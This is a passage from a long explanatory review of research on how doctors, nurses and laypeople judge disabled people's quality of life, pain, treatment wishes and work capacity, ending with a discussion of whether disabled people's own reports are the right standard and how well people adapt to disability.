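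Doctors who help patients recover over a longer period seem to expect more of life after a spinal cord injury. In a survey published in 2015, 91 emergency physicians and 89 rehabilitation physicians in the United States and Canada imagined having such an injury. The rehabilitation physicians were more optimistic about every level of injury and every part of life that the survey covered, including happiness, work, social relationships and sex.

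Working with patients through their recovery may have raised these doctors' expectations, but optimistic doctors may also be more likely to choose rehabilitation. The survey did not measure patient outcomes, so it shows that rehabilitation physicians are more hopeful but not whether they are more accurate. It also had no lay group, so it cannot show how the public's expectations compare with those of either specialty.

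In some places, a doctor who was hopeful about patients' quality of life after a spinal cord injury would be wrong. Mugisa, Kironde and Mwaka (2023), in *Quality of life of patients with traumatic spinal cord injuries*, studied 103 patients at a Ugandan hospital, on average 20.5 months after injury. Of these, 87.4% had a poor overall quality of life, 84.5% had medical complications, and most had no steady income. The two studies measured quality of life differently, but a Ugandan nurse who shared the American staff's expectations would have been roughly right about these patients. Expectations about life after a spinal cord injury are partly expectations about money, medical care and wheelchair ramps, which differ a lot between countries.

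### Asking doctors about disability in general

Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, surveyed 714 American doctors in seven specialties, including family medicine, neurology and orthopedic surgery. They asked the doctors how, in general, the overall quality of life of "persons with significant disability" compares with that of people without disability. On a five-point scale from a lot better to a lot worse, 82.4% chose a little worse or a lot worse. Laypeople did not answer the question.

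Iezzoni and colleagues see the doctors' answers as a sign of possible bias, but the answers don't show that 82.4% of the doctors were wrong. The question compares two large groups, and "a little worse" may be the right answer. A doctor could choose it while believing that most disabled people have good lives.

The evidence conflicts on whether disabled people have a lower quality of life than others. *Attitudes of healthcare professionals towards persons with disabilities* (Radlińska, Radliński and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which disabled people report more loneliness and lower overall well-being than other people. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* (Stahl, 2025) cites studies in which disabled people rate their quality of life about the same as others do. The 54.3% in Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews can't settle this without the corresponding figure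 for people who aren't disabled. The answer probably also depends on the disability. "Significant disability" covers blindness, paralysis and serious mental illness, and the doctors had to give one answer for all of them.

Among surveyed doctors who had graduated less than 20 years earlier, 84.4% said that quality of life was worse, compared with 81.7% of those who had graduated earlier. Having a disability or a disabled family member made just as little difference (84.0% against 81.7%). The more experienced doctors therefore largely shared their younger colleagues' opinion, whether or not it is correct. The survey left out rehabilitation physicians, who might have answered differently.

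Iezzoni and colleagues also criticize the idea of a disability paradox, which they call somewhat outdated. In their view, it assumes that people without disabilities have the authority to define a good life. They ask why disabled patients, unlike others, should have to justify to their doctors how they value their own lives.

### Effects on care

Low expectations could lead doctors to offer disabled patients worse treatment, but these surveys are weak evidence that they do. In Gerhart and colleagues' survey, 41% of the staff thought that attempts to resuscitate people after severe spinal cord injuries were too aggressive, and 28% thought that future quality of life should affect which treatments a patient gets. These answers are opinions and don't show how the staff treated patients.

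Only 56.5% of the doctors in Iezzoni and colleagues' survey strongly agreed that they welcomed disabled patients into their practices. Doctors' beliefs about disabled people's quality of life did not clearly predict whether they strongly agreed, but those who were very confident that they could give disabled patients equally good care had 3.5 times the odds of doing so. The researchers did not design the survey to test whether beliefs affect care, but its results suggest that practical worries about treating disabled patients may matter more than beliefs about quality of life in whether doctors welcome them.

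The most concrete evidence of harm comes from interviews with disabled people, which Iezzoni and colleagues summarize. Some doctors did not offer disabled women Pap tests, which screen for cervical cancer, or discuss contraception with them, because they wrongly assumed that the women were not sexually active. Some assumed that disabled women with early breast cancer would rather lose the whole breast than have surgery that preserved it, as if these women cared little about their bodies. Others believed that no one with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury and refused to give pain relief there, which left some patients in excruciating pain. This last belief is a mistake about the body more than about quality of life. Interviews cannot establish how often such things happen.

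Stahl cites evidence that, in decisions about life support, doctors who believe a patient has a low quality of life are more likely to call aggressive treatment futile and recommend comfort care. She also describes research on doctors who wrote do-not-resuscitate orders without the patient's or family's agreement, on the grounds that resuscitation was very unlikely to work. Some bioethicists had proposed that "very unlikely" should mean a chance below 1%, but many of these doctors put the patient's chance of survival well above that. This research shows that doctors apply "futile" loosely, but it doesn't show that disability was the reason.

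Stahl also returns to the Texas case of Michael Hickson, whose doctor said he didn't have much quality of life. When Melissa Hickson asked whether the doctor meant her husband's paralysis and brain injury, the doctor answered "correct". It remains unclear whether a ventilator would have saved him. Texas has amended its law to require hospitals to decide whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment "without regard to any judgment on a patient's quality of life".

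Such a law addresses only one of the possible mistakes. As Stahl points out, a disabled patient may think that doctors undervalue disabled people's lives and still not want every treatment that could prolong their own. A doctor who assumes that all disabled patients want every such treatment also ignores what the individual patient wants.

### Putting a number on a health state

To compare professionals with other people, researchers need a question that everyone can answer about the same life. One of the best known is the standard gamble. An interviewer asks you to imagine that you have a chronic illness and are offered a treatment that will either cure you completely or kill you at once. The interviewer then changes the chance of a cure until you can't decide between taking the treatment and staying as you are.

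If you reach that point when the chance of a cure is 80%, life with the illness has a value, or utility, of 0.8 for you, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. In general, if $p$ is the chance of a cure at which you can't decide, the utility $U$ of the illness equals the average value of the gamble:

$$U = p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p$$

The more someone minds the illness, the greater the risk of death they would accept for a chance at a cure, and the lower their $p$. Someone who barely minds it would risk death only for a nearly certain cure, so their $p$ is close to 1.

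Some people would rather die than live in a particular health state, so researchers need to offer them a different choice. In a common version, they choose between immediate death, with a value of 0, and a treatment that either cures them, with a value of 1, or leaves them in that state for life. If they find the two options equally good when the chance of a cure is $p$, then the state's utility $U$ satisfies $0 = p + (1-p)U$, so $U = -p/(1-p)$. With a 20% chance of a cure, for example, the utility is −0.25.

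Saigal, Stoskopf and colleagues (1999), in *Differences in Preferences for Neonatal Outcomes Among Health Care Professionals*, used the standard gamble in Canada. They interviewed 100 neonatologists (doctors who specialize in newborns), 103 neonatal nurses, 264 adolescents aged 12 to 16 and 275 of the adolescents' parents. About half of the adolescents had weighed a kilogram or less at birth, and the rest had been born at term. Each participant valued four or five health states common among children born very early, imagining living in each for 65 years.

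Sixty-four percent of the professionals and 45% of the parents rated at least one of the states worse than death. Neonatologists and nurses gave similar answers. The professionals gave lower values than both the parents of very small babies and the parents of babies born at term. The parents of term babies had not gone through an extremely premature birth with the adolescent in the study, so their higher values suggest that the gap isn't only due to parents defending the lives of their own disabled children.

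The gap was largest for the two most severe states. According to *Parents and health care professionals don't always agree*, a US health agency's summary of the study, parents and professionals valued mild and moderate disabilities about equally. The adolescents valued those milder states less than both groups of adults did, but valued the most severe states more than the professionals did. The professionals were therefore more pessimistic than both parents and adolescents only about severe disability.

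Griessel, Joubert and colleagues (2012), in *Attitudes of mothers and staff towards treatment and possible outcomes*, presented mothers and staff at two hospitals in Bloemfontein, South Africa, with adapted versions of the same health states. Instead of using the standard gamble, they asked whether respondents would prefer to have a child with these problems or no child at all. The table shows the percentage who would prefer to have the child.

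| The child | Pediatricians (17) | Nurses (39) | Mothers of very small newborns (55) | Mothers of children with multiple disabilities (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns slowly | 94% | 79% | 85% | 95% |
| Is sometimes anxious, angry or depressed | 94% | 85% | 78% | 95% |
| Needs equipment and another person's help to get around; is sometimes anxious, angry or depressed | 75% | 64% | 71% | 95% |
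| Has limited sight, hearing or speech; learns very slowly; needs equipment to walk, eat and wash | 25% | 51% | 53% | 68% |
| Is blind, deaf or mute; needs equipment to walk and help to eat and wash; is generally happy | 19% | 49% | 57% | 79% |

As in Canada, the groups' answers were close for the mildest problems and far apart for severe ones. There were so few pediatricians that only the differences for the last child were statistically significant. The groups also differed in many ways besides medical training. Most of the pediatricians were white and all had full-time jobs, while most of the mothers were Black and unemployed. The nurses also had professional training, but their answers about the last child were closer to those of the mothers of newborns than to the pediatricians'.

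The description of the last child includes the words "Generally happy and free from worry", yet about four in five pediatricians would rather have no child. They can't have been underestimating the child's happiness, because it was stated in the questionnaire. They may have been thinking of the burden on the family, or they may believe that a happy life can still be a bad one. Griessel and colleagues suggest that staff underestimate how well parents cope. That may be true, but a disagreement about what makes a life worth living would produce the same answers, and learning how such children fare would not necessarily resolve that disagreement.

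The pediatricians and mothers also disagreed about treatment. Griessel and colleagues asked whether doctors should try to save extremely premature babies even if survivors would have a 50% chance of disability. All the mothers said yes, compared with 67% of the nurses and 24% of the pediatricians. In an earlier study at another South African hospital, 57% of the staff but only 2.9% of the mothers would consider withdrawing life support from a child who would probably have a moderate disability.

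### Professionals, patients and the public

Specialists sometimes value a condition at least as highly as patients do. In *Whose utilities for decision analysis?*, Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues (1990) asked five groups to value life with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag: rectal cancer patients who had one, rectal cancer patients treated with radiotherapy instead, physicians and surgeons who specialized in the disease, and two groups of healthy people with no medical training.

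The specialists and the patients who had a colostomy both rated life with one significantly higher than the radiotherapy patients did. The radiotherapy patients had had the same cancer, but this evidently didn't give them the same view of a colostomy as people who lived with one. When Boyd and colleagues compared surgery with radiotherapy in a simplified decision problem, the expected benefit of each treatment depended substantially on whose values they used.

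For other conditions, professionals and the public can both be too optimistic by the patients' standard. In a study of severe age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision, patients gave the condition an average utility of 0.566. Clinicians gave it 0.821 and members of the public 0.857, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies in which patients and other people valued health states. In 28 comparisons with members of the public, patients' values averaged 0.27 standard deviations higher. At that difference, a randomly chosen patient would give a higher value than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58 times in 100. In 12 comparisons with professionals or with proxies such as relatives, the average difference was zero.

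This seems to favor the professionals, but the difference between the two results could be due to chance. The difference was clearest in studies where people marked a health state on a visual scale, with professionals and proxies giving about the same values as patients and the public giving lower ones. Even that contrast lost statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. Peeters also grouped professionals with proxies, so we can't tell how much of the similarity to patients came from the professionals.

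In studies that used the standard gamble, patients and other people gave nearly identical values. Peeters suggests this is because most people dislike risking death. Someone who would refuse even a small risk gives almost every illness a value close to 1, which leaves little room for differences between groups.

These average differences are much smaller than the gap in Gerhart and colleagues' survey, but most of the studies had patients value a written description. In the six comparisons where patients valued their own health, the gap was 0.67 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 where they valued a description. The people with spinal cord injuries in Gerhart's survey were also judging their own lives, and their injuries were more severe than many of the conditions in these studies. Peeters left out studies that asked people to guess patients' answers, so the results concern how people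 value a condition themselves rather than their predictions of patients' views. For example, a doctor who would hate to have a colostomy may know that most patients get used to one.

More recent research compares feelings and attitudes. Ochi and Kida (2026), in *Affective Responses of Healthcare Professionals and the General Public to Health Conditions*, surveyed 400 Japanese health professionals and 400 members of the public online. Everyone read short descriptions of stroke, a broken hip and spinal cord injury, then rated their reactions to a person living with each condition. On a scale from 1 to 5, negative feelings such as anxiety and sadness averaged 2.69 among professionals and 3.13 among the public for a broken hip, and 2.89 and 3.16 for stroke. For spinal cord injury the averages were 3.15 and 3.27, a gap that chance could explain. (The article's table appears to swap the labels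 for negative feelings and for avoidance of the person. The figures given here are the ones that match the article's statistical tests.)

The professionals' advantage was smallest for spinal cord injury, the condition that worried both groups most. But the professionals ranged from doctors and nurses to dentists and acupuncturists, many of whom rarely treat such injuries. The survey also can't show whose expectations were more accurate. One statement, that a person can live positively even with an illness or disability, came close to a judgment of welfare, but Ochi and Kida dropped it from the analysis for statistical reasons.

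Radlińska and colleagues reviewed 27 studies from 2015 to 2025 of health professionals' attitudes toward disabled people. Attitudes were moderately positive on average, and more positive among professionals who had more experience with disabled people, better-quality contact with them or training about disability. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so professionals who already had positive attitudes may have sought out more contact. A positive attitude also doesn't guarantee accurate expectations, because a doctor may respect disabled patients and enjoy treating them but still underestimate how much they like their lives.

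The direct comparisons therefore don't support the idea that medical work generally makes people gloomier about disability than the public. The best evidence for it is limited to severe disability in children, where neonatal staff gave lower values than parents did. The comparisons also don't show that professionals reliably come closer than laypeople to what patients report. Colostomy specialists shared patients' favorable view, but clinicians' views of macular degeneration were almost as far from patients' views as the public's were.

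## Judging an individual's pain, treatment wishes and capacity to work

A doctor who is too pessimistic about disabled people's lives in general may still judge an individual disabled patient well, because she can examine the patient and ask questions. Pain is a good test of such judgments, since a nurse and a patient can rate the same pain on the same scale within minutes of each other. Researchers can also check guesses about a patient's treatment wishes, but only when the patient is well enough to answer. For capacity to work, they can usually compare an assessor's opinion only with another assessor's.

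### Good ranking, low ratings

In ordinary clinical practice, professionals usually rate patients' pain lower than the patients do. Researchers reviewed 80 studies from 1990 to 2016, with 20,496 patients, and counted a difference only if it was at least 10% of the scale. Professionals underestimated pain in 62 of the studies and overestimated it in one, while the other 17 showed no difference that large. They also underestimated it in 10 of the 11 best studies. The gap tended to be wider when the pain was severe.

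However, another review, of 60 studies, concluded that professionals assess pain with moderate to good accuracy. The two conclusions are compatible because professionals can rank patients well and still give poor estimates, as the survival studies showed. *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers* (Prkachin, Solomon and Ross, 2007) uses the term "bias" for a general tendency to rate pain too high or too low. Suppose three patients rate their pain at 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a nurse rates it at 2, 4 and 6. Her ratings correlate perfectly with theirs, but each is two points too low. She would know whom to treat first but might still give all three too little pain relief.

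Real professionals don't rank patients nearly that well, and "moderate to good" is a generous description of their results. In a 1983 study that Prkachin and colleagues describe, the correlation between nurses' and patients' ratings was 0.38, so the nurses would put a random pair of patients in the right order roughly 62% of the time. Several other studies found little or no correlation. *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department* reports a slightly higher correlation, 0.46, for emergency physicians who watched recordings of patients at triage.

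Poor ranking may also explain some of the extra underestimation of severe pain. A nurse who can't tell patients apart and gives everyone the average rating, say 5, will underestimate every patient who reports an 8 and overestimate every patient who reports a 2, even if she has no tendency to play down severe pain. Consistent with this, nurses in a study of men recovering from prostate surgery were most likely to overestimate pain when the men reported none. But guessing the average can't make ratings too low overall, so there must also be a real bias behind the overall underestimation.

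The size of the bias depends on the kind of pain. In one emergency department, nurses rated patients' pain only 54% to 68% as high as the patients did. They underestimated pain most for muscle and joint injuries, abdominal problems and skin infections, and very little for headaches and fractures. An X-ray can confirm a fracture, but a nurse usually has only the patient's word for a headache, so the nurses weren't simply discounting pain whose cause they couldn't see.

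Professionals also rate pain too low when they already know what the patient said. In an experiment that Prkachin and colleagues describe, doctors and nurses watched videos of the faces of patients with shoulder pain. Those who saw only the faces gave ratings about 4 points below the patients' own on a 15-point scale. A second group also saw each patient's rating and still went about 2.5 points lower. A third group saw the ratings but were told that some patients were faking pain to get opioids, and rated the pain about 3.5 points too low. Because the last two groups knew the patients' ratings, their lower ratings reflect a decision not to take the patients' word for it rather than a misreading of their faces.

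It isn't clear how much harm misjudging patients' pain does. Cancer patients had considerably poorer pain management when they and their doctors disagreed about their pain. But in a study of people with recent back pain, those whose physiotherapists had underestimated their pain reported less pain and moved better four weeks later. Prkachin and colleagues suggest that a therapist who pays less attention to pain may encourage recovery. Regression to the mean could also explain the result. Patients who rate their pain unusually high on the first day will probably rate it lower a month later whatever the therapist does, and the high first rating also makes the therapist appear to have underestimated their pain.

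### Experience and lower ratings

Some studies have found a wider gap between professionals' and patients' pain ratings among more experienced professionals, whereas the gap should shrink if practice teaches professionals to judge pain. In *Physician experience is associated with greater underestimation*, 20 obstetrician-gynecologists and 92 patients rated the pain of the patients' procedures. The patients' ratings averaged 5.53. The gap was widest for the doctors with the most experience of such procedures, whose ratings averaged 1.49 points below their patients'. Male doctors also underestimated pain more than female doctors did. With only 20 doctors, it is hard to separate the effect of experience from that of sex, or from the habits of two or three experienced doctors who consistently underestimate pain.

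A study at a children's burn unit had a similar result. According to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *A Painful Reality* (2016), nurses tended to underrate children's pain during dressing changes, and those with less than five years' experience were more accurate than their more experienced colleagues. The nurses used a scale that scores a child's face, legs, activity, crying and response to comforting. The announcement doesn't explain how the researchers established the correct scores. Because the scale records behavior, "accurate" may mean that a nurse's score matched another observer's rather than what the child felt.

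In an older study of burn patients, more experienced nurses were more likely to underestimate pain, while less experienced nurses were more likely to overestimate it. More experience was therefore associated with lower pain ratings, but not necessarily with less accurate ones.

Prkachin and colleagues list four other studies that found no effect of experience. The review of 60 studies suggested extra training for professionals with under four years' experience and for those with over ten, which would fit a pattern of improvement followed by decline. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the children's burn unit, where the newer nurses did best.

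Some evidence suggests that experienced professionals give lower pain ratings, but it is inconsistent, and there is much less evidence that they get worse at telling which patients hurt more. In one experiment, people who had just watched many faces in strong pain became less willing to say that someone else was in pain, but they could still tell pain from no pain as well as before. If a long career has the same effect, a hospital could correct much of the error by adjusting its senior nurses' ratings upward.

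### Professionals and laypeople watching the same faces

Patients with advanced dementia often can't describe their pain, so nurses have to look for it in their faces. In *Decoding pain from the facial display of patients with dementia* (2013), 21 nurses and 21 laypeople of similar age watched 120 video clips of people, some with dementia, receiving slightly or moderately painful stimulation. The nurses rated the pain no higher or lower than the laypeople did, and no more accurately.

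Lautenbacher, Walz and Kunz got a similar result in *Using observational facial descriptors to infer pain*. They tested 32 nurses, who averaged over ten years' experience, and 30 laypeople, mainly secretaries and administrators. The observers watched 40 five-second clips of older people, half of them with dementia, receiving harmless or painful pressure from a device. For the painful clips, the observers' overall estimates of pain explained less than 1% of the variation in the older people's ratings of their own pain.

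The observers also scored details of each face, such as frowning or an open mouth. A formula based on seven of these details explained about 9% of the variation in self-reported pain using nurses' scores, and about 11% using laypeople's. Lautenbacher and colleagues fitted the formula to the same clips they tested it on, which inflates these percentages. Even so, both groups seem to have noticed useful signs that they failed to use in their overall estimates. Similarly, a statistical rule could predict survival from doctors' observations more accurately than the doctors could.

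Seeing a stranger's face for five seconds may reveal so little about how much pain the person is in that expertise can't help. A nurse on a ward also knows the patient's history and how he looked yesterday. Lautenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that nurses may use such information better than laypeople do. Their experiments show only that nursing doesn't make someone better at reading pain in a face.

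Nurses also had no clear advantage when the videos were longer and had sound. In Croatia, 31 nurses and 32 psychology students watched three volunteers endure electric shocks and heat. The groups' ratings differed significantly for only one of the six videos, in which a young woman smiled through the heat. She rated the intensity of her pain at 5.5 out of 10, which was closer to the nurses' average of 5.2 than to the students' 7.0. But she rated its unpleasantness at 5.7, which was closer to the students' average of 5.3 than to the nurses' 3.5.

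*Does Experience Influence Judgements of Pain Behaviour?* (2001) compared three groups' ratings of pain in videos of patients with shoulder pain undergoing physiotherapy assessments. Physical and occupational therapists gave lower ratings than people who had little or no experience of others' pain. People who had lived with someone in chronic pain gave higher ratings than the inexperienced group, so contact with people in pain evidently doesn't always lower ratings. All three groups rated the pain lower than the patients had, so the therapists were furthest from the patients' own ratings and those who had lived with someone in chronic pain were closest.

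Medical students' pain ratings suggest that beginners may be a misleading baseline for judging the effect of experience. Dirupo, Totaro and colleagues (2021), in *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*, showed video clips to 90 Swiss medical students and 30 laypeople. Students in their first two years gave higher ratings than students in their last two. But the senior students' ratings were no different from the laypeople's, and a second experiment with 52 people also found no difference between those groups. The comparison with laypeople makes it seem more likely that new students are unusually alert to pain and later return to normal. Without that comparison, medical school would have seemed to make people underrate pain.

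The study can't show which group was right, because the people in the clips were actors pretending to be in pain. It does show how people respond to a patient's own rating. After each clip, participants saw two ratings, one supposedly from the person in pain and the other supposedly the average from 20 medical practitioners. When they rated the clips again half an hour later, their ratings had moved toward both by similar amounts. Participants may have had good reason to listen to 20 practitioners, but only the person in the clip was supposed to have felt the pain.

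### Guessing what someone would want

The 68% figure given earlier for surrogates' guesses about treatment choices comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review covering 151 hypothetical scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than others and, more surprisingly, neither were those who had already discussed treatment preferences with the patient. Perhaps such conversations are too general to show what someone would want in a particular scenario.

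Doctors don't seem to do better. In *Substituted judgment* (1991), elderly patients with chronic illnesses said whether they would want resuscitation in their current health and if they had progressive dementia. Their close relatives and primary care providers guessed the answers. The guesses matched the patient's choice between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the scenario and who was guessing.

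A figure of 88% sounds impressive, but most of the patients wanted resuscitation in both scenarios, so a guesser could often be right by saying yes. The researchers therefore also calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected if the guesser said yes just as often but at random. Suppose 80 of 100 patients want resuscitation, and their relatives say yes for 80 patients and are right about 76 of the 100. Random guessing would match $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of the time, so kappa is $(0.76 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.25$. In the study, kappa never exceeded 0.3 for relatives or doctors.

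Someone who guessed that all 100 of these patients wanted resuscitation would be right 80 times, more often than the relatives, but would have a kappa of zero. A hospital that only wants to follow as many patients' wishes as possible might prefer these guesses, but they wouldn't help identify the 20 patients who don't want resuscitation.

The patients expected both groups to be much more accurate. About 90% thought their doctor would represent their wishes accurately, and 87% thought their family would. Only 7% had discussed resuscitation with the doctor, and 16% with the relative.

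Some studies found doctors less accurate than surrogates at predicting patients' treatment wishes, although doctors were better than relatives at predicting survival. Medical education helps someone judge whether a patient will survive on a ventilator, but it helps very little in judging whether that patient would want to live that way. Relatives, who at least know the patient, aren't very good at judging that either.

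People guess so poorly that even the crude survey-based rule described earlier did as well as surrogates. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a more ambitious predictor, a language model trained on a person's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, to predict that person's choices. They argue that such a tool is feasible and desirable, but they don't report a test of one.

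A fair test would compare the model's predictions with both a relative's predictions and the most common choice among similar patients, because a model might beat the relative just by predicting the common choice for everyone.

### Deciding whether someone can work

An assessor for an insurer or benefits agency judges what work a claimant can still do despite an illness or injury. The assessor may have to decide whether the claimant could return to their last job or do a different one, and for what share of normal working hours. The insurer or agency uses this opinion in deciding whether to pay benefits and how much.

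Two assessors often reach different conclusions about the same person. *Inter-rater agreement in evaluation of disability* (Barth, de Boer and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review in the *BMJ*, covered 23 studies of how well assessors agreed. On a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the median reliability was 0.45 in the 16 studies from insurance settings and 0.76 in the seven from research settings. Assessors agreed more when they used a standardized procedure, but the studies with and without one may have differed in other ways.

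*The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) describes two studies that tried to improve agreement between psychiatrists by using a structured interview about what claimants could do at work. A psychiatrist interviewed each claimant, and three others watched the recording. All four then estimated the claimant's capacity for suitable work, from 0% to 100%. In the first study, with 30 claimants, two psychiatrists' estimates were within 25 percentage points of each other in 62% of comparisons. The researchers trained psychiatrists more intensively for the second study, with 40 claimants, and the figure rose to 74%.

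The intraclass correlation hardly changed, at 0.43 in the first study and 0.44 in the second. The psychiatrists disagreed by fewer points in the second study, but the claimants also seem to have differed less from one another, so the psychiatrists were no better at telling them apart. The researchers didn't randomly assign psychiatrists to the two kinds of training, which makes it harder to attribute the smaller disagreement to the training.

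Most studies of work capacity measure only whether assessors agree, without checking their assessments against later outcomes. Following claimants to see who returns to work wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the assessment affects the result. Someone who loses benefits may need money badly enough to take a job that makes them ill, while someone who receives benefits may never find out whether they could have managed a job. These studies also provide little evidence on whether experienced assessors judge better than new ones, or than laypeople with the same file.

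## Whether people's own reports are the right standard

Critics who say that professionals are too gloomy about disability usually compare what professionals expect with what disabled people say about their own lives. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person's own report is the best evidence of their quality of life.
2. Disabled people report good lives.
3. Professionals expect disabled people to have bad lives.
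4. Therefore, professionals are mistaken.

Each of the first three steps is open to challenge. A disabled person's 8 out of 10 may not mean what a doctor's 8 means. The people who answer surveys may be unusually content. And a doctor who would hate to be paralyzed hasn't necessarily predicted what paralyzed people will say.

### What an 8 out of 10 means

Illness can change how people use a rating scale. Researchers call this scale recalibration, a form of response shift, which is a change in what someone's answers mean. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of someone who rates their chronic pain at 7 out of 10 before having a kidney stone and at 5 afterwards. The chronic pain hasn't changed, but the person now has something worse to compare it with. If becoming disabled has a similar effect, high ratings could hide a lot of unhappiness.

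People do recalibrate. In an experiment by the physician Peter Ubel and colleagues, older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health "for someone your age" than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the top was "perfect health" with no age given, they seemed to assume it meant perfect health for their own age. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 interview studies, lists ten that showed signs of recalibration. Patients often compared themselves with real or imaginary people in worse health.

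Ubel also helped to test whether recalibration explains why patients rate their illnesses higher than healthy people do. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008), asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). The conditions ranged from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, and included misfortunes such as a bad marriage. Patients ranked their own illness higher among the conditions than healthy people did, but rated the other conditions about the same. Lung patients rated diabetes as healthy people did, and diabetes patients rated lung disease as healthy people did. If patients were only using higher numbers, they would have rated everything higher and ranked their own illness where healthy people ranked it.

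This is good evidence that patients consider their own illness less bad than healthy people do. It is weaker evidence about how patients rate their lives, because they ranked the 25 conditions but not their own overall quality of life. A woman with lung disease could use the scale normally for the conditions and still mean "good for someone with my lungs" when she rates her own life.

Asking about mood at a particular moment leaves less room for interpretation. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) describes a study that asked dialysis patients about their mood in this way and found little evidence that they were less happy than healthy people. But mood is not the only thing people care about. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* (Graham and Naci, 2021) distinguishes between how someone feels from moment to moment and how they judge those experiences afterwards. Someone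 could do well on one and badly on the other, so even if we accept people's own reports, we still have to choose which kind to use.

### Contentment that comes from lower hopes

Patients may also become more content because they change what they want. Lacey and colleagues give the example of a woman who, after becoming disabled, cares less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits, and is happier as a result. Her higher rating is accurate, but some philosophers would hesitate to conclude that her life is going well.

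One worry about people's own reports is that they may reflect adaptive preferences, which people form to fit what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated these with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised the problem about women who had come to see hunger or domestic violence as normal. Some patients in *Response shifting* seem to fit the description, since they lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment.

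Whether such contentment counts depends on what makes a life go well. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* (Graham, 2021) sets out the main theories. If only the quality of experience matters, contentment is good however it came about. If getting what one wants matters, the answer may depend on whether we count people's current desires or those they would have had with more options. Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for people whatever their attitudes toward them, so contentment can't fully make up for losing one. But this wouldn't show that most disabled people have bad lives, since people who can't walk can still have typical goods on these lists, such as friendship and knowledge.

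Elizabeth Barnes, a disabled philosopher, argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that critics who dismiss disabled people's reports as the product of adaptive preferences assume what they are trying to prove. Everyone adjusts their hopes to their circumstances, and we don't usually doubt a teacher's happiness just because she once wanted to be a ballerina. To be more suspicious of a disabled person's adjustment, we must already believe that disability is bad for people. Barnes thinks that disability by itself makes people different rather than worse off, although it can be bad for someone in particular ways and society can make it much worse. Ron Amundson, another disabled philosopher, similarly accused bioethicists of bias in discounting what disabled people say about their lives.

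Barnes's objection is strong against anyone who dismisses the reports just because people have adapted. Many disabled people, unlike those in Nussbaum's examples, have also experienced the alternative. Someone who becomes paralyzed at 40 remembers walking, so her contentment can't come from ignorance of what it was like. But people who have lived both ways don't always agree. Ubel and other researchers found that former colostomy patients valued life with a colostomy less than current patients did. The former patients may have misremembered what it was like, or the current patients may have been making the best of it.

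One person's views can also change. In *A Matter of Taste?*, Pols and Limburg (2015) interviewed Dutch patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyzes people and kills about half of them within three years of diagnosis. Patients tended to put off having a feeding tube as long as they could because it symbolized their decline. Later, when eating had become exhausting or they were afraid of choking, the tube could be a relief. A doctor who wants to respect a patient's judgment must decide how to weigh her present dread of the tube against the relief she may feel in six months.

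### Before and after disability

Surveys include only people who are alive, able to answer and willing to. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* left out people with severe language or cognitive problems, and only 28 of the 45 people the researchers approached took part. None of the 28 had both significant physical disability and poor self-rated health, although some stroke survivors presumably have both.

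A single survey also can't show how content people were before they became disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee point out that in a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, people paralyzed in accidents were significantly less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group. Writers often cite that study, which had tiny samples, as proof that people paralyzed in accidents end up as happy as everyone else.

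Panel studies are more informative because researchers interview the same people year after year, including before some of them become disabled. In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas used two of these studies to follow 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who acquired a long-term disability. Their happiness fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little in the following years. In Oswald and Powdthavee's British data, where people rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7, that would be a fall of about half a point to one and a half points.

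Oswald and Powdthavee used the same two panels but found considerable adaptation. Among people too disabled to work, they estimated that those who could still manage daily activities such as dressing and climbing stairs recovered about 50% of the loss, and those who couldn't recovered about 30%. They suspect they found more recovery than Lucas because they compared each person only with the same person at other times, while Lucas's method also drew on differences between people. However, both analyses imply that much of the average loss remained.

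Changes in health can make people seem to adapt more or less than they do. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) objects that many of the people Lucas followed were older and may have been declining toward death. Their worsening health might explain why their satisfaction didn't recover. Conversely, if some people's disabilities go away, average satisfaction will rise even if nobody has got used to being disabled.

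Jones, Mavromaras and colleagues (2018), in *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being*, largely avoided both problems. They used an Australian panel of about 12,600 people of working age and separated brief disabilities from lasting ones. People who reported a disability in only one yearly interview soon regained all of their lost life satisfaction. Those with a severe disability that lasted at least three years showed little sign of regaining it even after ten years. At these ages, decline before death is unlikely to be the main explanation.

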